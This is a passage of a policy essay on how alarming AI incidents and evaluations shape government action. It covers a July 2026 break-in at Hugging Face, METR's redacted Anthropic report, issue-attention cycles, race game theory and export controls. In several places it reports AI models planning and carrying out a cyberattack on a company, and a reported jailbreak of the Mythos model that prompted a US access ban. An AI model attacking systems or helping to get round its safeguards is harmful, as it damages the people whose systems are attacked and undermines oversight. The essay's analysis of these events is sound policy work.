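Klonick concedes that the incident happened and that safety researchers had warned of one like it for years. Her criticism of OpenAI's account is persuasive, but her fear about its effects seems exaggerated. The Kill Switch bill would also require companies to report safety incidents, the first remedy on her own list. Incident reporting was the idea governments took up most widely after July, and it makes sense whether a powerful model or a careless company caused the incident.

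### When experts accept the facts and still disagree

Many of the experts who accepted that the break-in was serious drew opposite conclusions from it. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, called it a turning point, the first cyberattack that AI had conceived, designed and carried out. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI renewed calls for an international ban on developing superintelligent AI. The security expert Bruce Schneier thought attempts at control were futile and that policy should turn to defence. He also says in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) that any regulation would have to be global, which feels impossible at present.

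CEPA, a think tank, published a commentary that blamed safeguards instead. Hugging Face had asked a commercial frontier model to help it fight off the attack, but the model's safety restrictions hindered the effort, so the company switched to an open Chinese model, which worked. The commentary warned against hasty laws and restrictions on Chinese open models. A government that would rather not limit AI can therefore cite a respectable expert without disputing the facts of the break-in.

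Doubters can also point to earlier alarms. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse, then released it nine months later, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Such episodes make the next warning easier to ignore. But a warning can look false because people acted on it. If attackers never exploit the flaws that Mythos found, one reason may be that software companies repaired them.

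Repeated alarms can also add up. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, told Fortune (2026) that the break-in might not lead to regulation by itself, but that American regulators had now had several wake-up moments. Some commentators unsympathetic to the worried camp also made concessions. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face hack shows why we shouldn’t trust AI* refers to "AI doomers" but grants that they have a point in asking for more oversight. More oversight is much less than a treaty, but sceptics may accept it without changing their view of the ultimate risk.

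### What can a foreign government learn from redacted evidence?

On 5 November 2026, METR published an alarming finding that outsiders could not fully check. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* assesses how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. It doesn't test a single model, but faster progress would leave governments less time to respond to any dangerous capability.

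According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models for the analysis. The main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

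| METR's estimate | Recent progress compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement | About 2 times as fast; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Anthropic's models on the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, with other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. The figure across all developers is lower, which METR says may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

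Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the material could accelerate other developers. METR kept the right to disclose the redactions, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the redactions covered the analysis of bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge whether the acceleration will continue.

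A foreign government still has some reasons to believe METR, which has publicly disagreed with Anthropic before. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the private data probably changed some minds.

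A suspicious government could reply that the finding suits Anthropic, whose chief executive had called in September for companies to slow down. But Anthropic had played down the acceleration in public, which a company that wanted to exaggerate would not have done. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher.

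From the public evidence, a foreign government could reasonably conclude that Anthropic's progress has probably sped up and that AI is probably a large part of the reason. It could not confidently tell whether the increase is modest or nearly threefold, or whether it will last. A government inclined to wait could accept the figure of 1.4 for all developers and call the rest unproven.

China would find it hardest to get the missing evidence, because disclosure might help Chinese companies that compete with Anthropic. Anthropic therefore has the most reason to withhold evidence from the government whose agreement would matter most. China withheld data from the inquiry into the origin of COVID-19, so it should be familiar with the problem of withheld evidence, but it might still not trust Anthropic's conclusions.

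Even a friendly country's parliament has had trouble getting the full report. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for it on 27 November. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

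The British government also gets evidence from its AI Security Institute, which continues to test the most capable models before their release, according to a minister's answer in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026). But testing a finished model does not directly show how quickly its developer is building the next one.

Byrne (2026) replied to Anthropic the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. If the company agrees, the committee can judge the evidence for itself. It could then tell other governments that the evidence is convincing, but they would have to take the committee's word for it, as they now have to take METR's.

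## Why do policy windows close so quickly?

An alarming result may be able to convince the doubters, but it has to do so before the policy window closes. A month after METR published its finding about Anthropic, a British parliamentary committee was still asking for the full evidence. Most windows close sooner than that. The public may lose interest, officials may decide they have done enough, opponents may organise, or another crisis may draw attention away.

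### Downs's issue-attention cycle

Anthony Downs's 1972 essay describes how American interest in domestic problems rises and falls. A blog post, *Issue-attention cycle* (2018), reproduces the main passages. The cycle has five stages:

1. Pre-problem: the problem exists, and may be at its worst, but only experts and interest groups worry about it.
2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm: a dramatic event alerts the public, and people expect the government to solve the problem soon.
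3. Realising the cost: people learn that a solution would be expensive, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem.
4. Gradual decline of interest: some people get discouraged, some avoid a subject that frightens them, and others get bored. By then another problem is usually attracting alarm.
5. Post-problem: interest revives only now and then, but programmes and institutions set up during the alarm carry on.

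Since cost as well as boredom ends the alarm, a cheap remedy has a better chance of passing in time.

Downs thought a problem was likely to go through the issue-attention cycle if most people did not suffer from it, if it arose from arrangements that benefited a majority or a powerful minority, and if it was not exciting in itself. The dangers of frontier AI fit this description well. They have harmed few people, many people use or profit from the technology, and a test report is much less gripping than the televised riots Downs had in mind.

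Hogwood (1985) tested part of the theory by comparing public concern with organisational activity in government. The activity peaked when concern was highest or just afterwards, so governments tend to build institutions while people care. Downs was probably too confident that these institutions would last. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, an anti-poverty agency that still existed in 1972. Congress replaced it in 1975 and abolished its successor in 1981, though some of its programmes, such as Head Start, survive.

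### Why officials move on

Downs wrote about the public, whereas Kingdon was more interested in people in and around government. Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows* summarises Kingdon's explanations of why windows close, and past disasters provide examples of most of them.

Officials often feel they have dealt with a problem once they pass a law or announce a decision, even if the problem remains. Congress's main law after Deepwater Horizon sent money to the Gulf states and did nothing for drilling safety. An AI developer can create the same feeling by announcing safeguards together with an alarming result, as Anthropic did in 2025.

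A failed attempt can also close a window, because its supporters stop spending time on a proposal that seems unlikely to succeed. Senate Democrats failed to lift the cap on drillers' liability in 2010, and the cap was still in place five years later. Sometimes the window closes because the crisis passes or because the officials change. The change of officials mattered when the United States proposed amending the International Health Regulations under one president and rejected the amendments under the next.

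Kingdon's last reason is the lack of a proposal. Commons Library describes it as no single alternative emerging, which also covers cases where several proposals exist but their supporters cannot agree on one.

In the Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that a crisis temporarily concentrates authority in a few officials or experts, who can bypass the people who would normally block them. The window closes when authority returns to its usual holders and interest groups regain their influence. Those groups have an advantage over the public because a company that stands to lose a great deal from a bill will follow it for years, while most voters have too little at stake to do so.

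A new crisis can also draw attention away from the old one. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) note that attention often lurches to another problem before policymakers have time to work out options for the first. There is good evidence that competing news affects what governments do. Our World in Data's *How many deaths make a natural disaster newsworthy* describes a study by the economists Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg of more than 5,000 natural disasters and 700,000 stories on American television networks between 1968 and 2002. They found that the US government was less likely to send relief if a disaster coincided with the Olympic Games. The Games don't affect how much help the victims need, so the most likely explanation is that they kept the disaster out of the news.

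### How fast does attention fade?

News coverage of major American disasters and attacks returns to normal in about ten days. Lugos and Gruppi (2026), in *Tracking the Temporal Dynamics of News Coverage of Catastrophic and Violent Events*, collected 126,602 online articles around twelve events between 2019 and 2025, half of them environmental disasters and half shootings or other attacks. The articles ran from a week before each event to thirty days after it. The share of articles published each day peaked on the fifth day at 8% for disasters and 9% for attacks, compared with about 3% for other local news, and was back to that level after ten days. In stories about attacks, "legislation" became a prominent word only around day 30, when most of the coverage was already over.

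Attention on social media can fade faster still. *Hurricanes and hashtags* (Arnold, Dewhurst and colleagues, 2020) counted English-language mentions of Atlantic hurricanes in a sample of about 10% of all tweets from 2009 to 2019. It measured how long each storm took to receive 90% of the attention it would get in a year. Storms usually took between one and four days, and Hurricane Harvey, which did the most damage, took 15. Hurricane Maria took 175 days, although its peak attention was the lowest of the eight most damaging storms. Maria killed more than 3,000 people, and the crisis in Puerto Rico lasted for months.

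The Gulf oil spill of 2010 also held attention for an unusually long time. In three and a half years of tracking American news, Pew Research Center had found that most disasters were "one week wonders". The spill received more coverage than any other story from 20 April to 28 July, about fourteen weeks. Yet the response in Congress showed that prolonged attention does not guarantee action.

International coordination needs attention in several countries at once, but disasters get much less attention abroad than at home. Fetzer and Garg (2025), in *Social and Genetic Ties Drive Skewed Cross-Border Media Coverage of Disasters*, matched 3,769 disasters to 135 million articles from 466 news sources in 123 countries. Foreign coverage of the affected country rose by an average of 7.4% in the three days after an earthquake and 2.9% after a technological accident, but they could not detect a reliable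 increase after floods and droughts. Coverage grew substantially when a disaster killed more than 20 people. Their model predicts that a storm that kills 100 people in Bangladesh will get about as much extra coverage in Germany as one that kills 43 in Italy. An alarming AI test that harms nobody would not involve deaths, which most reliably attract foreign reporters.

None of these studies measured attention to AI, so they can't show how quickly interest in the July break-in faded. Weekly counts of news stories from July to December, or a poll that repeated the same question about AI risk, would be better evidence than data on hurricanes. A bare evaluation result would probably have less political effect than a hurricane. The policy analyst Anton Leicht argues in *Against Wake-Up Calls* that near-misses have very little political effect, and gives the example of evaluations that catch an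 unreliable model before release. Leicht also warns that investigators may take so long to establish AI's part in a cyberattack or an epidemic that the policy window will have closed. In July this took only five days, from Hugging Face's report to OpenAI's disclosure, because OpenAI came forward.

### What happens to the money?

Budgets show whether governments stay committed after public attention fades. In the United States, the Public Health Emergency Preparedness programme has paid for laboratories, disease surveillance and emergency planning since 2002. It supports 62 state, local and territorial health departments, according to the advocacy group Trust for America's Health (2026). A companion programme prepares hospitals. Truthout's *Underfunding Public Health Is a Decision to Let People Die* reports that between the early 2000s and 2022, the first programme's budget fell by 48% after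 inflation and the hospital programme's fell by 61%. In the 2024 fiscal year they provided $654 million and $240 million respectively, according to GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The H1N1 pandemic, the West African Ebola epidemic and the start of COVID-19 each brought new alarm during this decline, but none restored the regular budgets to their earlier level.

Foreign aid for health has followed a similar pattern. *Financing fragility and pandemic preparedness in Central Asia*, a policy review, reports that donors spent $37.8 billion on the health response to COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021. In 2025 total health aid fell by 21%, the largest single-year drop on record, which the review attributes to the closure of the US Agency for International Development. It calls the pattern "panic and neglect". Neglect may be the wrong word for 2025, since a new administration closed the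 agency deliberately. The 21% figure also covers all health aid, not just preparedness. Preparedness was short of money even during the pandemic. *Global investments in pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* reports that a literature search in early 2022 found ten articles on the subject, all of which said that the world was investing too little.

Institutions can outlast the alarm that created them and still lose their funding. In September 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention launched a network that looks for viruses in wastewater. By 2026 it was also tracking measles and bird flu, but the Washington Examiner's *CDC wastewater surveillance funding drying up* (2026) reported in May that the network's money would run out unless Congress added more. An AI incident channel would also need permanent staff, and might struggle to keep its funding after a few quiet years.

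### Attention against the speed of law

| What happened | Time after the event |
|---|---|
| Coverage of major US disasters and attacks returned to normal | 10 days |
| The Gulf oil spill was the biggest story in US news | First 14 weeks |
| States adopted the nuclear notification convention | 5 months |
| The United States passed the Oil Pollution Act | 17 months |
| States adopted the revised International Health Regulations | 26 months |
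| The IMO adopted the double-hull rule | 35 months |
| States adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety | 8 years |

Even the nuclear notification convention took much longer to finish than a burst of news coverage normally lasts. Governments finished it because they had committed themselves early. The IAEA's Board ordered a draft in May 1986, which gave the work staff and a timetable that did not depend on headlines. The convention also placed little burden on anyone, so no large group had a reason to spend the summer fighting it.

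Common standards take longer to negotiate because negotiators have to settle the technical details. They also cost money, and a long negotiation gives those who would pay for them more time to resist. Governments can move faster when they are only tightening an existing rule, as the EU did after the Prestige oil spill.

Verification is harder still, because inspectors must see what governments and companies keep secret, and states must agree on who may see what before they sign. The 1987 missile treaty followed six years of interrupted talks rather than one shock. None of the oil spills, reactor accidents or epidemics led quickly to limits that outsiders could verify.

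The response to the July break-in has followed the same order so far. The United States and China promised an incident channel after 67 days, while common standards and verification have only been requested.

### The American fight after July

Opponents of new restrictions acted within days of OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July 2026. On 24 July a group of companies, including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, published a letter urging the US government not to ban open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI and Google signed later. On 27 July dozens of companies led by Nvidia announced the Open Secure AI Alliance to develop open tools for defending computer systems. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, interprets both moves as an attempt to prevent a crackdown on open models.

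The argument was about open models, although the models that broke into Hugging Face were closed. Many people in the industry expected open models to catch up within three to six months. Users can sometimes remove an open model's safeguards, and its developer cannot recall downloaded copies. Nvidia replied that defenders need models they can inspect and run themselves, and cited Hugging Face's use of an open Chinese model against the attack.

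The break-in may not have been the only reason for the letter. On 20 July, the day before OpenAI's disclosure, Axios reported that the Trump administration was considering a ban on the leading Chinese models. Whatever the reason, within a week companies were arguing about a ban on open models, which would not have changed how OpenAI ran its tests.

Anthropic stayed out of the alliance and did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he had never called for a ban on open models and would not support one. He wanted the government to test every model above a certain level of capability, open or closed, before release.

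Legislation then became the main dispute, as people who wanted federal rules argued with each other about which rules to have. In September Amodei called for the industry to slow down, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. The government would have had to show a court that a catastrophe was imminent before it could block a model. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, and Anthropic promised to rewrite that part.

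Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) followed in November. It proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators based inside the laboratories, and government power to block dangerous training. It also proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause.

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". An industry captures regulation when it bends the rules to its own advantage, for example by imposing costs that smaller rivals can't afford. The suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic could pay for assessments more easily than a start-up and had drafted a bill itself. But it does not show that the proposed rules are bad. Nvidia, which led the campaign for open models, also has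 a commercial interest, because it sells chips to the companies that build them.

Congress does not appear to have passed a law on frontier models by 5 December. Its term ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses, so the sponsors would have to start again in the new Congress. Members had Anthropic's draft, Amodei's plan, the AI Kill Switch Act from July and a suggestion of strict liability from the September hearing to consider, but no single alternative had emerged.

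### When incidents recur

A second event can reopen a window, though perhaps not for long. The GDELT Project, which monitors news worldwide, tracked coverage of the April 2015 Nepal earthquake. Its *Towards a Generalized Model of Media Fatigue* found that coverage levelled off after about fourteen days, almost exactly as it had after a disaster in Vanuatu. A magnitude 7.3 aftershock then brought a new surge on 12 May, which faded within 72 hours according to the project's *The Nepal Earthquake at Three Months*.

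Policymakers may respond to repeated incidents more than news organisations do, as they did after the tanker accidents that revived MARPOL and again after the Prestige spill. *Towards understanding the drivers of policy change*, a study of tuberculosis policy in South Africa, summarises Kingdon's view that a focusing event has only a passing effect unless firmer indications of a problem accompany it. Further incidents can provide those indications. Downs also thought that a problem that had once alarmed the public would keep getting more attention than one the public had never noticed.

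Leicht expects later shocks to matter less than the first. By the time a second one comes, politicians have already taken positions and laws have been drafted or passed, so there is less left to influence.

The events of 2026 partly support both views. After Mythos in April and the run of incidents in July, governments were still returning to the subject in September and November, long after coverage of an ordinary disaster would have ended. They made the most progress on incident reporting, which few organised groups opposed. The American position on limits hardly moved, and by November both sides had spent months preparing their arguments.

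If another serious incident happened in early 2027, there would be several draft laws in Washington, and the British government would hold the G20 presidency and want an agreement. The Open Secure AI Alliance would also already be in place.

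## Could alarm drive states apart?

An alarming result could also make states less willing to cooperate, because a dangerous capability is usually also valuable. A government that learns of it may want limits, or it may want the capability before its rival gets it. Mythos brought central bankers together to share information in April 2026, but it also worried Beijing and led Chinese companies to seek their own versions, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

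### The race as a game

Suppose two states each decide whether to race to build a powerful AI system or to hold back. Three quantities determine how well each one does:

- *a* is the advantage a state gains if it has the system and its rival doesn't.
- *r* is the loss it suffers if the rival has the system and it doesn't.
- *h* is the harm that each project is expected to do to both states, whoever runs it, through accidents, theft or loss of control.

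If both states hold back, each gets 0. If only one races, it gets *a* − *h* and the other gets −*r* − *h*. If both race, neither gains a lead but there are two dangerous projects, so each gets −2*h*.

Racing is the better choice if *a* is greater than *h* when the rival holds back, or if *r* is greater than *h* when the rival races (since −2*h* must be greater than −*r* − *h*). A state's choice therefore depends on whether it fears the technology more than it hopes to profit from having it alone, or fears the rival having it alone. The invented numbers below show how a finding could change that choice.

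| What states believe | *a*, *r*, *h* | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the finding | 2, 4, 1 | 1 | −5 | −2 | Race |
| The system is more powerful than they thought | 4, 8, 1 | 3 | −9 | −2 | Race |
| It is harder to control | 2, 4, 3 | −1 | −7 | −6 | Do what the rival does |
| It is far harder to control | 2, 4, 5 | −3 | −9 | −10 | Hold back |

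In the first row both states race and get −2, though each would get 0 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. News that the system is more powerful makes the dilemma worse, because a state gains more by racing alone and loses more by falling behind.

News that the system is harder to control can turn the dilemma into a problem of trust. With the numbers in the third row, each state would hold back if it thought the other was at least 50% likely to do the same. Verification would help most here, because neither state wants to cheat unless it suspects the other will. In the last row, a state would hold back even if its rival raced.

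A finding that convinces only one state may not lead to restraint. If Washington believed the payoffs in the third row while Beijing still believed those in the first, Beijing would race. Washington would then race too, because racing would give it −6 and holding back would give it −7.

Real findings rarely change only one of the game's three quantities. Mythos, for example, made AI more useful to whoever held it and more dangerous if criminals stole it. If all three quantities double, all the payoffs double too, and the states keep racing. The game also treats each government as a single player with only two options. In practice, governments can share warnings while they race, and companies do most of the racing.

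### Three earlier shocks

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. It could do little except send radio signals, but the missile that put it in orbit could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. The Soviet Union had announced a successful test of that missile in August, but few Americans had paid attention.

Within a year Congress had created NASA and passed the National Defense Education Act, which paid for teaching in science, mathematics and languages. By 1959 the budget of the National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, had about tripled. Many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. In 1961, satellite photographs helped show that the United States was ahead. In the terms of the game, Sputnik raised *r* and barely changed *h*, because Americans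 learned from it that a rival was ahead but nothing new about the danger of rockets in general. The nuclear powers paused their nuclear tests in late 1958 and began negotiating a ban, but public fear of radioactive fallout contributed much more to that than Sputnik did.

The attacks of 11 September 2001 at first brought states closer. Seventeen days later the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1373, which obliged every UN member to make financing terrorism a crime. The resolution took effect much faster than the nuclear conventions of 1986, partly because the Council can bind all members without waiting for them to ratify a treaty.

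The invasion of Iraq in March 2003 then divided the same governments, with France and Germany opposed. Supporters of the invasion had favored removing Saddam Hussein since well before the attacks. In January 1998, foreign policy conservatives including Donald Rumsfeld and Paul Wolfowitz urged President Clinton to do so in an open letter, and by 2001 the two men held the top two posts at the Pentagon. The 9/11 Commission found no evidence that Iraq had helped al-Qaeda carry out the attacks, so the war did not follow from the facts of what happened on September 11. As Kingdon would have expected, people who already had a solution attached it to a new problem.

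The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 is the best counterexample to the race argument. The United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Diplomatic messages took so long that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, announced over Moscow radio that he would withdraw the missiles. The two governments agreed on a direct hotline in June 1963, and in August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Negotiators had disagreed for years about how many inspections the Soviet Union would allow, so the treaty left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from abroad.

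Both leaders had been frightened by the prospect of a war that would kill their own citizens, and a few more warheads would have protected neither of them. This resembles a rise in *h* with little to gain from a lead. Even so, the arms race continued. Both countries kept testing nuclear weapons underground, and the Soviet Union, which had been the weaker side and had backed down, greatly expanded its force of long-range missiles over the rest of the decade.

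No AI incident has yet frightened the US and Chinese governments in this way. In the July 2026 break-in, an American company's models attacked another American company, and China suffered no losses.

### The export control order of June 2026

The game also leaves out the option of holding the rival back. This option is unusually ready for the United States to use, because a 2018 law already lets the Commerce Department control exports of new technologies. By contrast, there is no treaty text or team of inspectors for an international limit on AI.

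On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners. It also gave the public Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to stop foreigners from using either model, and Anthropic switched both off.

Accounts differ on who lost access because the order covered fewer people than it ended up affecting. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered only foreign nationals, wherever they were, including those living in the United States and the company's own foreign staff. But it took effect at once, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everybody. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence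 Day?* (2026) nevertheless described restrictions for "non-US users". Members of the Dutch parliament made the same assumption, and Aerdts (2026), the state secretary, replied that all users had lost access.

Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate cause seems to have been a test. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said another company's claim to have jailbroken Mythos, or bypassed its safeguards, had alarmed the administration. The official added that the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own defences.

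Anthropic says researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, keeping Fable 5 from China would not have denied China the ability shown in the test, but might have denied it other abilities.

Fortune (2026) suggested that the order may have been more about Anthropic than about foreign users. Anthropic had already clashed with the Pentagon over using its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). But Anthropic was not the only target. The government was also putting OpenAI's model through reviews that OpenAI called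 unsustainable, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The government also lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, once the company had trained a filter to block the reported technique. It had let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. Security worries and the dispute with Anthropic probably both played a part.

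No other test finding of 2026 seems to have led a government to act so quickly and forcefully. Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed an executive order that made testing voluntary and ruled out mandatory licences. A frightening result can evidently overcome a government's dislike of regulation for a while, but here the government acted alone and against allies as well as rivals.

### How allies reacted

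Allied governments mostly asked for access or for models of their own. DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) reports that Britain requested an exemption and the United States refused. At the G7 summit that week, President Emmanuel Macron of France led talks on supplying the most advanced models through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for broad access. Anthropic's Dario Amodei urged the leaders to cooperate and "resist the temptation to splinter".

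Some states were already moving apart. Bergen and Nussbaum (2026) report in *Trump's Anthropic crackdown sets off AI alarms for US allies* that the French prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced a civil service tool built on models from Mistral, a French developer, and said France could not rely on the goodwill of certain partners. A British minister, Al Carns, argued that Britain needed its own advanced AI, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said it was never a good idea to have only one option.

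The order doesn't explain all of this. The EU had launched a programme to reduce its dependence on foreign technology earlier in June (Axios, *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, 2026). The order's practical effect was also small. Aerdts told the Dutch parliament that the damage to business would be limited because access had returned, and that Europe had no model of its own to match Fable or Mythos. So the order gave allies a stronger motive to build frontier models but did little to help them do so. If they succeed, more states will have to sign a future agreement.

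Resentment of Washington may also have made common rules more attractive. Canada, Germany and the Netherlands signed the call for international standards in September, though the July break-in is the more likely reason for its timing.

### Controls on both sides in the autumn

On 16 October China proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports that China would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence or core government functions. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps. AsiaOne cites July reports that Chinese officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai whether to restrict foreign access to the companies' most advanced models.

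Alarm was at least part of the official reason for the controls. The commerce ministry said they were partly meant to prevent misuse, including by systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own. But Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as routine and not aimed at any country, and a list that also covers solar panels can't be mainly a response to Mythos.

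The American rule of November has even less to do with any test result. Chinese companies had been renting advanced American chips in data centres outside China, which let them avoid controls on shipping the chips to China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. With some exceptions, they also need one to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. The United States was already restricting chip sales to China in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, so this rivalry began without an alarming evaluation.

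Dialogue advanced in the same months. China published its draft three weeks after the two governments announced their AI dialogue and incident channel. The American chip rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and spoke in favour of minimum guardrails. Some officials worked on both the chip rule and the incident channel. BIS (2026), the export control bureau, states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed the channel.

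A warning channel, like the US-Soviet hotline of 1963, doesn't require either side to give up a lead. Limits on capability are harder to combine with export controls. A government that believes it can hold its rival back by restricting chip exports has less reason to accept limits in exchange for the rival's restraint, and the rival has more reason to suspect that any agreed limit would keep it permanently in second place.

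## What would have to be ready beforehand?

Governments have written new rules after some shocks but not after others. If preparation explains part of the difference, people who want an AI agreement can start preparing before the next alarming result. People who have studied past disasters for lessons about AI often name five conditions for an international agreement: an institution that can convene states, clear attribution, harm that crosses borders, favourable politics, and a solution ready to adopt.

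Wilkinson and colleagues at Chatham House name four conditions for international coordination, based on COVID-19, the 2007–08 financial crisis and the WannaCry cyberattack. Leaders have to frame the event as a shared threat, and somebody needs legitimate authority to act. Procedures for turning decisions into rules must already be in place, and the main players' incentives must align.

### A banking crisis and a cyberattack

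The financial crisis hit every major economy at about the same time. More than $2 trillion in asset value disappeared, banks failed and lending froze. Central banks and finance ministries already had emergency powers and already met in the G20 and a small body called the Financial Stability Forum. In April 2009 the G20's leaders turned the forum into the stronger Financial Stability Board, and by the end of 2010 bank supervisors had agreed on the Basel III capital rules. Poorer countries also suffered but had little say in the new rules.

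In May 2017, the WannaCry attack infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, locking people's files and demanding payment in bitcoin. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. An independent researcher stopped it on the first evening by buying a web domain. Many organisations had not installed a repair that Microsoft had released two months earlier. Britain centralised its response to cyberattacks afterwards, but states agreed on very little. Wilkinson and colleagues think this was because no international institution had jurisdiction. They also credit WannaCry with helping to establish that hospitals are off limits to state hackers, but the UN norms they cite date from 2015, so at most the attack reinforced them.

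### The cases side by side

| Shock | Institution | Clear attribution | Harm across borders | Favourable politics | Solution at hand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torrey Canyon, 1967 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Binding convention after 32 months |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | Yes | Only after the treaty | Predicted | Yes, by 1987 | Partly | Binding cuts after 28 months |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Binding conventions after 5 months |
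| Exxon Valdez, 1989 | Yes | Yes | No | After US pressure | Yes | Binding rule after 35 months |
| SARS, 2003 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Binding regulations after 26 months |
| Financial crisis, 2008 | Yes | Broadly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Common standards after about 27 months |
| COVID-19, 2019 | Yes, but distrusted | Disputed | Yes | No | Partly | Binding amendments after 53 months; treaty not in force |
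| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Voluntary guidelines |
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | Yes | Yes | Little | No | Yes | No treaty |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Yes | Yes | Slight | No | Yes | Voluntary action plan |
| WannaCry, 2017 | No | Months later | Yes | No | For the software only | No new agreement |

Favourable politics separates the first six cases from the last five perfectly, but this is partly circular, because the easiest way to tell whether governments' interests were aligned is to see whether they reached an agreement. The condition is only useful if someone can observe it beforehand, as in 1979, when four governments said openly that nuclear safety was a national matter. The Exxon Valdez case shows that one powerful state can change the politics by closing its ports.

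Harm across borders is the next best predictor of success. It was present or predicted in five of the six successes, and substantial in only two of the other five cases. A ready solution is a weaker predictor than its reputation suggests. Governments turned down workable proposals after Three Mile Island, Deepwater Horizon and Fukushima. Clear attribution didn't help in those three cases either.

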